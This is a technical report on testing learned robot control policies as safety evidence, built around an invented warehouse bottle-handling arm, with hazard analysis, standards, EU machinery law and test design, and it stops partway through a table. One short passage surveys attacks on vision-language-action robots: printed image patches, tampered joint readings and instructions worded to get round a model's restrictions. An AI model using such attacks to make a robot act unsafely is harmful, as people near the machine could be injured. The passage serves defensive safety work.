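# Robustness testing of learned robot policies as safety evidence

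## Learned robot policies and the question of safety evidence

Robustness testing of a robot means deliberately changing what the robot senses, or the scene around it, and measuring how its behaviour changes. It matters most for robots that run on a neural network instead of hand-written rules, because nobody can tell from the network's millions or billions of numerical weights what an arm will do when a lamp fails or a person leans in. Engineers call such a network a policy, meaning a learned program that maps a robot's observations to its next movements.

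Most robots at work today are an older type, single-purpose industrial machines that repeat jobs such as spray-painting cars. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts their number at around 5 million. Learned policies are only now reaching the factory floor. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its model had sorted metal brackets into trays on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success, in what it called a pilot (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba*, 2026).

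A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day, as Rachman and colleagues point out. Some of those mistakes may only delay the robot by a second, while others could injure someone. Whoever decides whether the robot may work near people needs to distinguish between these mistakes, but a success rate combines them.

### A hypothetical arm

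This report uses an imaginary robot as an example, and all the numbers given for it are invented. The robot is a six-jointed arm on a fixed pedestal in the packing room of a drinks warehouse. It lifts full glass bottles out of a crate, one at a time, and stands them on a waist-high shelf. Staff push trolleys along an aisle beside the shelf, and now and then one of them reaches across to take a bottle.

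One camera looks down on the crate and shelf, a second sits on the arm's wrist, and sensors report the angle of every joint. The policy also receives a written instruction, "put the bottles on the shelf". It was trained on 400 demonstrations that staff recorded in the same room, in daylight, with green bottles. The arm receives 20 movement commands a second and needs about 20 seconds per bottle, so one bottle takes about 400 commands. Each complete attempt to move a bottle, in the room or in a simulator, counts as one trial. A scanner covers the aisle and stops the arm when a person comes near. The scanner is a safety function, a protective function that engineers build to a reliability standard and keep separate from task software such as the policy.

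### From observations to movements

The arm works in a loop. Its computer feeds the latest camera images and joint readings to the policy, together with the instruction, and gets back a short sequence of future commands, called an action chunk. It sends some or all of the chunk to the arm, then repeats the process until the task ends. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), which describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence, sets out the same loop and adds that the robot often executes only the first part of each chunk. The bottle arm's policy predicts 16 commands and the arm executes eight, so a new chunk begins every 0.4 seconds.

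The policy learns all this by imitating recorded examples. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), an operator moves a pair of small "leader" arms by hand while two larger arms copy them, and the system stores the leaders' joint positions and the images from four cameras 50 times a second. The policy then learns to predict, from the images and the current joint positions, where the operator would move the joints next. A conventional controller inside the motors drives the larger arms to those positions. After training on 50 demonstrations, or about ten minutes of recording, the policy succeeded 80 to 90% of the time on tasks such as slotting a battery into place.

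This method is called behavioural cloning. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise log π(a_t, …, a_{t+k−1} | o_t), summed over all recorded moments t, where π is the policy, a is a command, o is an observation and k is the length of a chunk. This trains the policy to rate the commands the operator gave as the most likely ones. The formula has no term for bottles, shelves or people, so a collision lowers the score only if it shows up as a departure from what the operator did.

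Two designs dominate. One, the diffusion policy, starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a chunk of commands, with the current observation guiding each step. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) adopted this method largely because people do the same job in several ways. In one of their tasks, the robot has to push a block and can go round it on the left or on the right. The average of the two routes leads straight into the block, but the diffusion policy learned both routes and committed to one in each trial. Testers have to remember that, because the starting numbers are random, the same image can produce different movements on different occasions.

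A vision-language-action model, or VLA, builds on a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, which developers then train further on robot demonstrations. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a VLA: an encoder that turns camera images into numerical features, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into commands. Many decoders use diffusion or a faster relative called flow matching, so VLAs and diffusion policies overlap. The model that Ai and colleagues describe has about 5 billion parameters, 860 million of them in the part that generates movement. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters, whose decoder turns noise into a finished chunk in four steps.

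### How small errors grow

Suppose the gripper arrives five millimetres too far to the right and catches the bottle by the shoulder, so that it hangs at a tilt. The staff who recorded the demonstrations always held bottles upright, so the wrist camera image is now unlike any in the training data. The policy's next chunk of actions is therefore unreliable and may tilt the bottle further. Errors can build up in this way because the policy's actions affect its next input, whereas a wrong answer in ordinary image classification doesn't change the next image.

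Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express the problem as a bound on the expected number of mistakes. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations the demonstrator visited, and the task lasts T steps, the chance that it ever leaves those situations is at most about Tε. After that it may, at worst, go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are up to T, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With the bottle arm's 400 steps and an invented error rate of one in 10,000, independent errors would add up to 0.04 mistakes per bottle, while the bound allows 16.

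That result counts each step as right or wrong, which suits moves in a game better than motor commands, which are always slightly off. For continuous commands, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved a more pessimistic result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. For some tasks, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in use that exceed its training error by a factor exponential in the length of the task, even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Their proof constructs two possible systems, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Any policy that copies the expert closely enough to score well in training destabilises one of the two.

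These are worst cases, and current policies partly avoid them, chiefly by predicting commands in chunks. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) shows that over H steps the worst-case growth factor is of order 2^H for a policy that predicts one command at a time, and (k+1)^(H/k) for one that executes k commands per chunk and predicts all of them well. Over 20 steps, that is about a million for single commands and 121 for chunks of ten. According to the paper, growth is closer to the square of H for arms whose commands specify a position to reach, as many do. In its trials on Libero, a set of simulated household tasks, chunking raised average success from 68.9% to 89.2% on a suite of 90 tasks, and from 19.8% to 88.7% on a suite of ten.

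A policy that issued one command at a time, each based on a slightly old observation, matched or outperformed chunking on the 90 tasks, with a 94.0% success rate. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that much of chunking's benefit comes from relying on earlier observations, which have had less time to drift from the demonstrations.

Other remedies change the training data. Ross and colleagues let the half-trained policy act and asked the expert to label the situations it got into. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that random disturbances during the demonstrations also help, because the recordings then contain recoveries. Zhao and colleagues warn that such disturbances can ruin the demonstration itself in delicate work. Handling a crate of full glass bottles would count as delicate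 work.

A policy's score on an open-loop test may not show how well it will perform a task. An open-loop test gives the policy recorded observations and compares its commands with the recorded ones. Errors can grow only in a closed-loop test, where the policy's own movements produce the next observations. In several of the Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found almost no difference in open-loop error between predicting from the current observation and predicting from an older one, yet chunking still brought a large gain in success.

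Because of chunking, the policy cannot respond to anything that happens in the room during the 0.4 seconds between observations. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 60 centimetres in that time, which is a good reason to have the scanner.

### Three ways for an input to change

Ordinary variation is change that the training data already covers. The 400 demonstrations, for example, include many small differences in the angle of the bottles in the crate and in the daylight over the morning. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it meets in use, as when the warehouse starts working evenings under lamps, a supplier switches to clear glass, or a trolley knocks the overhead camera two degrees out of line. The boundary depends entirely on the training data. Clear glass would be ordinary variation if the training data had included clear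 bottles, so a tester who does not know what the demonstrations contained cannot tell whether a test examines ordinary variation or distribution shift. Developers acknowledge that distribution shift is a weakness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the fact sheet for a VLA that runs on the robot itself, lists limited generalisation to tasks outside the training distribution as a known limitation.

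An attacker, by contrast, chooses inputs because they cause failure. Li and colleagues catalogue printed patches that mislead the cameras, tampering with the joint readings, and instructions worded to get around a model's restrictions. Google DeepMind has released a test of such instructions, with hundreds of disguised unsafe requests. Infobae reports that the language model supervising the company's robots resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for an earlier model.

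The distinction affects whether test results can be weighted by how often a condition occurs. The warehouse can find out how many evenings a year the arm will work under lamps and weight its results to match. An attack has no such frequency, because someone who finds a wording that works will use it again, so a resistance of 99.5% is a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, treats attacks as a security question and leaves them out of functional safety altogether. A perturbation is a deliberate, controlled change that a tester makes to the inputs or the scene. It can imitate any of the three, so the tester should state which.

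### Sensitivity, robustness and safety

Input sensitivity is how much a policy's output changes for a given change in one input. Whether it should be high or low depends on the input. The next action chunk should change if someone slides a bottle three centimetres to the left, but not if someone repaints the wall.

Robustness is how well the policy's behaviour holds up over a whole trial under a stated set of perturbations. Sensitivity does not determine robustness, because the next chunk may correct a one-centimetre error caused by a reflection, while a two-millimetre deviation may grow, as described above, until the bottle falls.

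Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, define robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes, and safety as keeping risks within stated limits. To assess the bottle arm's safety, testers should count hazardous events, those that could cause harm, such as striking a person or knocking over a bottle, whether or not the task succeeds.

The three can easily diverge. Suppose testers aim a bright lamp at the crate and successes fall from 190 in 200 trials to 140, but in each of the 50 extra failures the arm stops above the crate with an empty gripper. The policy is not robust to glare, but these failures only delay the warehouse's work and hurt nobody. Now suppose the arm places its bottle correctly on the shelf, but its elbow knocks the neighbouring bottle into the aisle as it draws back. A script that checks only whether a bottle is in the right place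 records a success. Kim and colleagues cite this kind of hidden unsafe behaviour as one reason they focus on manipulation.

In the third case, which is the easiest to misread, the policy ignores the one part of the image that should stop it. Testers lay a dummy hand on the shelf where the next bottle should go, and the policy's commands barely change. On a sensitivity chart this looks like robustness, and the success rate may not change at all. VLAs can also ignore their written instructions in this way.

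Kim and colleagues count a robustness result as safety evidence only if it is explicitly tied to reducing a hazard, avoiding an unsafe state or keeping a failure from spreading. Their idea of safety extends beyond collisions, and would cover an arm that lets go of a bottle before the shelf is underneath it or one that keeps working after its camera has fogged over. Some developers have begun to report safety separately from success. Alongside the Mercedes-Benz figure, Google DeepMind stated that a new method for checking the robot's reasoning raised safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people, according to Infobae. Safe task completion is the right kind of quantity to report, but the increases do not show how many tasks still ended unsafely.

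A safety case has to bring such results together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, traces the idea's formal introduction to British nuclear power regulation in 1965. It quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A benchmark score can be part of the evidence, but it doesn't supply the argument or address the particular application and environment. Suppose the bottle arm's policy scores 97% on a public set of simulated tasks. The score doesn't measure how the policy performs in this aisle or with these bottles, and it doesn't record whether any of the failures could have hurt someone. It also leaves out the scanner, on which the safety of people in the aisle may depend more than on the policy. Someone still has to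 argue how the 97% bears on safety in the packing room, including during the evening shift.

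## Stating the safety claim and what the policy is responsible for

A test can support or refute a safety claim only if the claim specifies a harmful event, a limit on how often it may happen, and the conditions in which that limit holds. "The arm copes well with changes in lighting" has none of these. Engineers derive testable claims from hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a machine could hurt someone.

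The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which will govern new machinery from January 2027, requires a manufacturer to start by setting the limits of the machine, meaning its intended use and any misuse that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour. The manufacturer then lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how probable each injury would be, decides which risks need reducing, and reduces them. A hazard is a potential source of injury, such as a full glass bottle held above a concrete floor. The risk also depends on how often the arm drops a bottle and whether anyone is standing there. Reaching across the shelf while the bottle arm is working counts as predictable misuse, even if a sign forbids it.

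One common form of the analysis scores each possible failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. Chambers (2025) did this for a driverless factory vehicle. The vehicle's vision system might misread the scene in unfamiliar lighting and miss a person in its path. This failure scored 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, while a path planner's failure to settle on a route scored 168. Chambers recommended addressing the vision failure with more robustness testing and software to detect anomalies in the sensor data. The product ranks failures but is not a probability, so a tester can use it to decide to test lighting first, but not to decide how many missed people would be too many.

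*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) starts from hazards and then measures success rates for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by a reward signal. One of the hazards was breaching a minimum separation. The controller succeeded in every baseline run, in 90% of runs with a new type of obstacle and in 55% of runs in heavy wind, and it breached the separation under both changes. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate in heavy wind to 95%. Whether 95% is enough depends on how much harm a breach could do. Someone has to decide what rate is enough before the retraining, because otherwise the team may accept whatever rate it produces.

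### The AID project's glovebox arm

*Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a fuller example, the University of York's AID project, which studied how a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning could work safely inside gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which nuclear workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. The team built a mock-up with an industrial arm, a two-finger gripper, two depth cameras, 3D-printed fuel pellets and a makeshift glass wall that the researchers could use to cause visual problems.

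They began with a functional failure analysis, in which a team lists what the system is supposed to do and works out how each function could fail, what the consequences would be, and how severe they would be. One of the bottle arm's functions is to hold a bottle. It might drop the bottle, keep hold when it should let go and drag the bottle back off the shelf, or grip too hard and crack the glass.

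The York team added a software hazard study, SHARD, aimed particularly at the learned controller. In SHARD, analysts trace each piece of information through the software and ask whether it could be missing, present when it should not be, early, late or wrong. For the bottle arm, they might list under "late" a camera image that freezes for a second, so that the policy plans two or three chunks of movement from an outdated scene. Under "wrong", they might list a joint sensor that reads three degrees off. Both can go straight into a test plan as perturbations.

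The two analyses produced a set of top-level safety requirements. The arm must classify objects correctly and put them in the right place, handle them safely, complete its tasks reliably, and leave the glovebox and the arrangement of things inside it intact. The team linked each requirement to one or more severity classes. They also wrote down their assumptions, which affect what any test result means:

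- Someone disentangles the objects before the arm handles them. If a worker leaves two tools hooked together, the safety argument no longer covers the job, however good the test results were.
- Nothing depends on manual correction or on sensors outside the system. A tester therefore has to count a failure even if a watching operator could have stepped in.
- The autonomous system carries all the responsibility for safety. This suits a sealed box, where nobody stands within the arm's reach and a scanner that looks for people would have little to do.

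"Safe handling" still needs a numerical limit before a test can refute it. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) set such limits for a simpler robot, a simulated delivery vehicle, using a version of AMLAS, York's method for arguing that a machine-learned component is safe. Their hazard study found that about 20 time steps in total inside certain zones could put the goods at substantial risk, and that a damaged vehicle endangers the people sent to fetch it. They required the vehicle to have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its destination before running out of energy, to spend no more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone, and to have at most a 0.1 probability of collision.

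Even these requirements need tighter wording. The hazard study counted total time in the zones, but the requirement could also refer to a single stay. A vehicle that makes three visits of ten steps fails if the limit applies to total time but passes if it applies to each stay. The collision requirement seems to attach the figure of 0.1 to not colliding, so a reader could take it as a demand to avoid collisions one time in ten.

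Imrie and colleagues apply their limits to whole missions because it is hard to specify which single movement is safe in which situation, and the learner is meant to find that out. They also note that a learned controller has the same requirements as the whole vehicle only when it has complete control. If it only steers, for example, the engineers have to work out its share of the vehicle's requirements.

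### Which part of the system prevents which hazard

The bottle arm's policy moves every joint, but it does not have to be responsible for controlling every hazard. For each hazard, the designers can assign that responsibility to a separate safety function, a monitor that restricts the policy, or the policy itself.

Separate safety functions include fences and other guards, limits on the force the arm can exert, and speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the arm as a person approaches. Their great advantage is that engineers can design them without knowing what the policy will do. Suppose a scanner that detects people and the arm's brakes together need half a second to stop the arm, which can move at no more than one metre a second (all figures here are invented). A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 75 centimetres in that time, and the arm covers at most 50. The scanner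 must therefore trigger a stop when the person is at least 1.25 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error and outstretched hands. This calculation holds for any policy, as long as something other than the policy enforces the speed limit.

A force limit protects a passer-by from a hard blow, but it does almost nothing to prevent broken glass or cuts from it. A push of about two newtons, applied 25 centimetres above the base, tips over a full 1.3-kilogram bottle. Limits for contact with people are far higher. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, gives 140 newtons for a steady squeeze on the hand. The arm could knock every bottle off the shelf, or hold a broken bottle neck against someone's wrist, while staying below that limit.

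A runtime monitor is a program that watches the robot and stops it, or hands over control, when something looks abnormal. It can deal with hazards that give some warning, as long as stopping helps. For example, it could halt the lift when a bottle starts to tilt over the crate, or keep the elbow out of the space above bottles already on the shelf, but it can't help once a bottle has left the gripper.

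The remaining hazards come from how the policy does its ordinary work, such as where it grips a bottle and how close to the edge it puts the bottle down. The table divides up the bottle arm's main hazards.

| Hazardous event | Separate safety function | Monitor | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm hits a person in the aisle | Scanner stops the arm in time | Can slow the arm earlier | Not relied on |
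| Gripper squeezes a hand on the shelf | Force limit reduces the injury | Can stop the arm if it detects the hand | Should avoid the hand |
| Bottle slips out of the gripper | No protection | Can halt the lift if the bottle tilts first | Must grip it well |
| Elbow knocks over a bottle on the shelf | Force limit is too high to react | Can keep the elbow out of that space | Must steer clear |
| Bottle stands over the edge and falls later | No protection | Can check the position after release | Must place it well |

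In the last case, the error happens before the person arrives. The arm may be standing still when the bottle falls and hits them, because the scanner stopped it when they arrived.

Stopping can also create a hazard. Under the European Union regulation, nothing a machine is holding may fall, even when the power fails, so the gripper must keep its hold during an emergency stop. The regulation also puts safe design first, then protective devices, then warnings. A five-centimetre rail along the edge of the shelf would stop many bottles from falling into the aisle, and showing that it works would not require testing a neural network.

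### Whether certified safety functions are enough

Some engineers would rest the whole safety case on protective functions separate from the policy, reasoning that these keep people from harm however unpredictable the policy is. Functional safety, the discipline of making protective functions reliable, already has methods for estimating how often a scanner or a brake will fail, and retraining the policy doesn't change those estimates. A technical report from two international standards bodies (ISO/IEC, 2024) treats the use of non-AI functions to protect AI-controlled equipment as a separate subject from the use of AI inside a safety function.

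The opposing view is that such protection is inadequate for general-purpose robots. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that existing frameworks suit deterministic systems in controlled settings, not machines that make decisions in changing ones. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a data company, goes further and argues that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already made a mistake. His example, reported in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), is a home with children, pets and half-hidden objects. He is right about the earlier mistake, but that is also the reason to have collision avoidance, which works whichever earlier decision was wrong. Riccardo Mariani of Nvidia, whose talk ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026, takes a middle position. He considers functional safety alone too narrow for robots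 run by AI and recommends redundant and diverse systems, with monitors that detect when a robot has left its intended conditions. Cass and Mariani both work for companies that sell into this market.

The opposing view is stronger for robots that balance. A fixed arm with good brakes stays where it is when a scanner cuts its power, but a two-legged robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Open-ended instructions are also a difficulty, because engineers build a safety function against a hazard they have thought of, and they can't list every hazard for a robot that accepts any written request and may one day pick up a kettle or a knife.

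The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether someone can specify the robot's tasks and surroundings in advance. For the bottle arm they can, but in three rows of the table, all involving glass, a certified function offers no useful protection. The safety case can rely on the scanner for blows, but it needs evidence about the policy for the glass hazards.

### Standards and law in December 2026

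The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1, whose current edition dates from February 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers the design of the robot alone, as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers its integration into a workplace. Part 1 applies in industrial settings and not where the public has access, so it would apply to a robot in the packing room but not in a shop. Its scope does not distinguish between programmed and learned control. A manufacturer can give the arm sound brakes and protective stops under this standard without producing any evidence about how the policy handles a bottle.

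ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, sets out how people and robots can share a space, including the force limits mentioned above. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated most of its content, so a supplier who offers evidence against ISO/TS 15066 alone should restate it against the newer standard. The limits apply to contact between the robot and a person's body, and they are the same when a learned policy controls the robot. They don't cover objects the robot might drop.

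No finished standard yet covers industrial robots that must balance. ISO began the ISO 25785-1 project because ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility and the standard for service robots leaves out industrial sites. ISO lists the project at the committee draft stage. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 told a conference that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish in about May 2028, ZDNet Korea reported. She said it has to address a new hazard, robots falling when they lose power. The planned scope in DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* excludes nuclear sites and dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. The project doesn't cover the bottle arm because it stands on a pedestal.

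ISO/IEC TS 22440 will most directly address how to trust a learned component. Mariani expects it to cover risk analysis, failure modes, verification and monitoring, with requirements that become stricter as models grow more complex and that also depend on how the models are used. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, its guidance part covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional functions that protect AI-controlled systems, as did the 2024 report that preceded it. The specification is still in preparation, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Developers can use the drafts as guidance but cannot yet claim to comply with a published specification.

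Unlike these documents, the EU machinery regulation is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006, and covers companies that build machines for their own use. If the warehouse operator assembled the arm itself, it has a manufacturer's duties. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" that works with some autonomy must not act outside its "defined task and movement space". The regulation does not set a failure rate or prescribe a robustness test. If an objective cannot be met with the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

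Stricter rules apply to machine learning that performs a safety function. An independent body must assess any safety component "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and any such system built into a machine. This rule does not cover a policy that only moves bottles. If the manufacturer removed the scanner and relied on the policy to avoid people, the rule could apply to the policy. It could also apply to a learned monitor, since European Commission guidance gives AI that detects abnormal system behaviour as an example of a safety function. The manufacturer can assess a conventional scanner itself by following a recognised European standard.

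The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) argues on its company blog that a model counts if it learned its behaviour in training, even if nobody changes it afterwards. But the regulation refers to the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which fits a model with frozen weights less well than one that keeps learning. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a company that sells a frozen person detector would be wise to budget for an independent assessment.

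In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the EU's machinery rules and the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. AI now fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only for automation. A component can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, which is arguably true of a policy controlling an arm that carries glass beside an aisle. But a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) explains that the "high-risk" rules apply only if the machine is also in a category subject to independent assessment, and an ordinary robot arm isn't in one. The UK government expects few machines to qualify at present. The bottle arm's policy could therefore injure someone without ever having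 had an AI-specific assessment, partly because its provider decides its intended purpose.

For machines that do qualify, the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI Act's requirements, such as those on data and documentation, to the machinery regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the interval a two-year limbo. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. A manufacturer still has to prevent bottles from falling, but nobody has specified how much testing of a learned policy would show that it has done so.

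### The bottle arm's claim

The warehouse managers have to set their own limit, and they can work backwards from injuries. Suppose the arm moves 1,000 bottles a day and the managers will tolerate at most one cut that needs treatment in 1,000 working days (about four years), or one per million attempts. Suppose also that somebody is close enough to be hurt in one of every 20 hazardous events, and that one in 50 of those leads to such a cut. Then the arm can cause at most one hazardous event per 1,000 attempts, because 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 is one in a million. These figures are invented. In practice, the managers couldn't take the one in 20 from the share of the day when someone is in the aisle, because a person reaching across the shelf may be what makes the policy fail.

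The claim is that, with the scanner working and within its operating domain, the arm causes fewer than 1 hazardous event per 1,000 attempts to move a bottle. The operating domain is the written list of conditions in which the robot is permitted to work. The rate is an average over those conditions, weighted by how often each occurs in real use. Engineers call these frequencies the operational profile.

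The limit allows almost one hazardous event a day, but nearly all of these would be fallen bottles with nobody near. A blow to a person also counts as a hazardous event, and one a day would be intolerable, so the scanner has to meet a much stricter limit of its own. Meeting the claim would not satisfy the law by itself, because the managers would still have to fit the rail if it reduced the risk further.

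The operating domain covers the packing room in daylight or under its lamps, with green or clear bottles, the crate in its marked place, the overhead camera within two degrees of its original aim, and staff in the aisle. It excludes cracked bottles, a crate anywhere else, and deliberate attacks. The 400 training demonstrations show only green bottles in daylight, so the safety evidence for much of the domain has to come from tests.

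## Choosing the perturbations and defining failure

The bottle arm's claim covers an average over its operating domain, so the test plan starts from the written list of conditions in that domain. Testers can vary each condition, such as the light, the colour of the glass or the aim of the overhead camera. Other factors, such as a frozen camera image or a joint sensor that reads three degrees off, come from the hazard study because they aren't on that list.

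Published benchmarks can help testers find perturbations they have missed. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 perturbations of the simulated Libero tasks by where they enter the robot's control loop. Ten change the camera input, four the instruction, three the arm's readings of its own position, three the commands sent to the motors, and two the objects in the scene. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies only the hardware, including worn gripper pads and a control loop that runs at the wrong speed. *See What Matters* (2026) describes another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, whose perturbations include starting the arm from randomly altered joint angles.

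### Setting ranges from site data

For each of ten factors, the table lists one measurement that could provide a realistic range for the warehouse. The last column shows the mildest and strongest settings that Chen and colleagues used, unless it cites another source.

| Factor | What to measure in the packing room | Range in a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Camera aim | How far the camera has turned, from a daily photograph of a marker on the pedestal | 5 to 15 degrees |
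| Lighting | Hourly light-meter readings at the crate | Main light dimmed to between 90% and 34% |
| Background | What appears around the shelf in one saved image an hour | 1 to 5 extra objects |
| Image noise | How much each pixel varies between images of a still scene | 1 to 5% of full brightness |
| Bottle type and position | Diameter of each type delivered, and where bottles stand in the crate | Cui and colleagues: table and objects 1 to 10 cm higher or lower |
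| Starting pose | Joint angles at the start of every attempt, from the arm's log | Cui and colleagues: whole arm moved 1 to 15 cm |
| Instruction wording | Every instruction the software sends in a month | 3 to 24% of characters corrupted |
| Friction and mass | Pull needed to drag a full bottle out of the closed gripper, dry and wet | Within 25% of normal, up to half or double |
| Delay | Longest time in a week from a camera image to the resulting movement | 1 to 5 control steps |
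| Joint faults | Gap between reported and true angles at a fixed mechanical stop | Random error of about 0.6 to 2.9 degrees |

The benchmark ranges can't replace the measurements. Cui and colleagues state that they do not claim even their mildest levels match drift measured in real robots. The smallest camera shift in the table is five degrees, but the bottle arm's operating domain allows only two, so a score at five degrees neither supports nor refutes the claim.

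Suppose the daily photographs show the camera within half a degree of its original aim for three months, except on two mornings after a trolley had knocked it 1.6 and 2.4 degrees out (all figures invented). Testers could then run trials at zero, one and two degrees. The 2.4-degree morning fell outside the operating domain, so the managers must either widen the domain and test there, or have someone check the camera before each shift. A few trials at four degrees are still worthwhile because they show how badly the robot would perform if that check failed. Measurements can also miss rare conditions. A week of light readings in June won't include low December sun coming through the loading door.

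Some perturbations have nothing to cause them at a particular site. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) attributes garbled instructions to speech recognition errors and brightness shifts to unstable automatic exposure. The bottle arm receives the same typed instruction every time. If testers can confirm this in the software log, they can drop the wording factor and use those trials for other perturbations.

The camera deserves the most careful measurement. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models averaged 58% success under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot, while lighting changes reduced success much less. According to the paper, this is because moving a camera or a robot changes how an object's position in the image relates to where the arm has to go.

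Other faults don't show in the images. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests, the arm always moves 2 to 25 degrees off the commanded direction, as it might after a bad calibration, and the first image is identical to the one in a normal run. Extra training on varied images had raised one model's success with a turned camera from 70% to 87%, but it barely changed the model's success with this fault. A tester who changed only the camera would have rated that model robust.

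Testers also have to decide where in the system to inject a fault. Cui and colleagues found that adding noise to the arm position reported to the policy hardly changed success, but feeding the same noise to the controller that drives the joints cut one model's success from 96% to 47% with errors of two centimetres. A real sensor fault would probably affect both the policy and the controller. Chen and colleagues, however, found that noise in the reported gripper position was among the most damaging perturbations, leaving models with 39% of their normal success on average. Both teams tested some of the same models, so the disagreement may come from how they injected the noise or from the larger rotation errors that Chen and colleagues used. The warehouse would have to test its own arm. It should also test a constant three-degree error separately, because random errors partly cancel out across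 readings but a constant error does not.

### Editing the image or changing the scene

A tester can edit the pixels after the camera captures them, or change something in the scene, such as the lamp, the bottle or the crate. Editing pixels is quick and exactly repeatable, and it can be done on recorded images without running a robot. Six of the ten camera perturbations in Chen and colleagues' benchmark edit pixels, and the other four move the simulated camera or change the lights.

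Editing a camera image does not reproduce the physical effects of the change it depicts. One of those six edits covers 5 to 36% of the image with a splash of water, milk, coffee or juice. A real splash might also wet a bottle and make it slip out of the gripper, but the edit does not alter the contact forces. Edits can also make the camera views inconsistent. If a tester recolours a green bottle in the overhead image only, the wrist camera still shows green glass. Clear glass is also hard to paint in because it distorts the shelf behind it, and the distortion changes as the arm moves.

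Changing a simulated scene keeps the camera views consistent and lets friction and weight take effect. It misses effects that the simulator models badly, which for this arm probably include reflections in curved glass and the grip of rubber pads on a wet bottle. Changing the real scene produces all the physical effects, but it takes time, can't be repeated exactly, and sometimes breaks glass. Plastic bottles would make those trials safer, but they weigh less and slide differently.

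A perturbation can also make the task impossible. Cui and colleagues tested for this by replaying human demonstrations, corrected for the fault, and by checking whether the cameras could still see the relevant objects. In 5% of the trials with a changed camera, at least one of those objects was never visible. A benchmark of ability has reason to treat such trials separately, since no policy could be expected to succeed in them, but a safety test should keep any that can occur on site, because the arm should not knock bottles over even when it can't see the crate.

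### One factor at a time, in pairs or at random

The simplest design changes one factor per trial. Chen and colleagues matched every perturbed trial with a normal one with the same task and starting arrangement, so they could attribute a difference in success to the perturbation. With 40 tasks, 22 perturbations, three strengths and five repeats, plus 200 normal trials, this took 13,400 trials per model. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran 200 simulated trials for each pairing of a task with one of 19 perturbations. One of the 19 combines all the others, so it is a severe test but doesn't show which change caused a failure.

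Changing one factor at a time can't reveal failures that need two causes, such as clear glass combined with lamp light. A pairwise design uses a short list of conditions in which every setting of each factor appears at least once with every setting of every other factor. A random joint design draws new settings for all the factors in each trial, at the frequencies found in real use.

The table compares how long they would take for the bottle arm, using invented figures. The comparison omits wording, which leaves nine factors, each with a normal setting and two changed ones. A trial takes one minute, including the reset.

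| Design | Conditions | Trials | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
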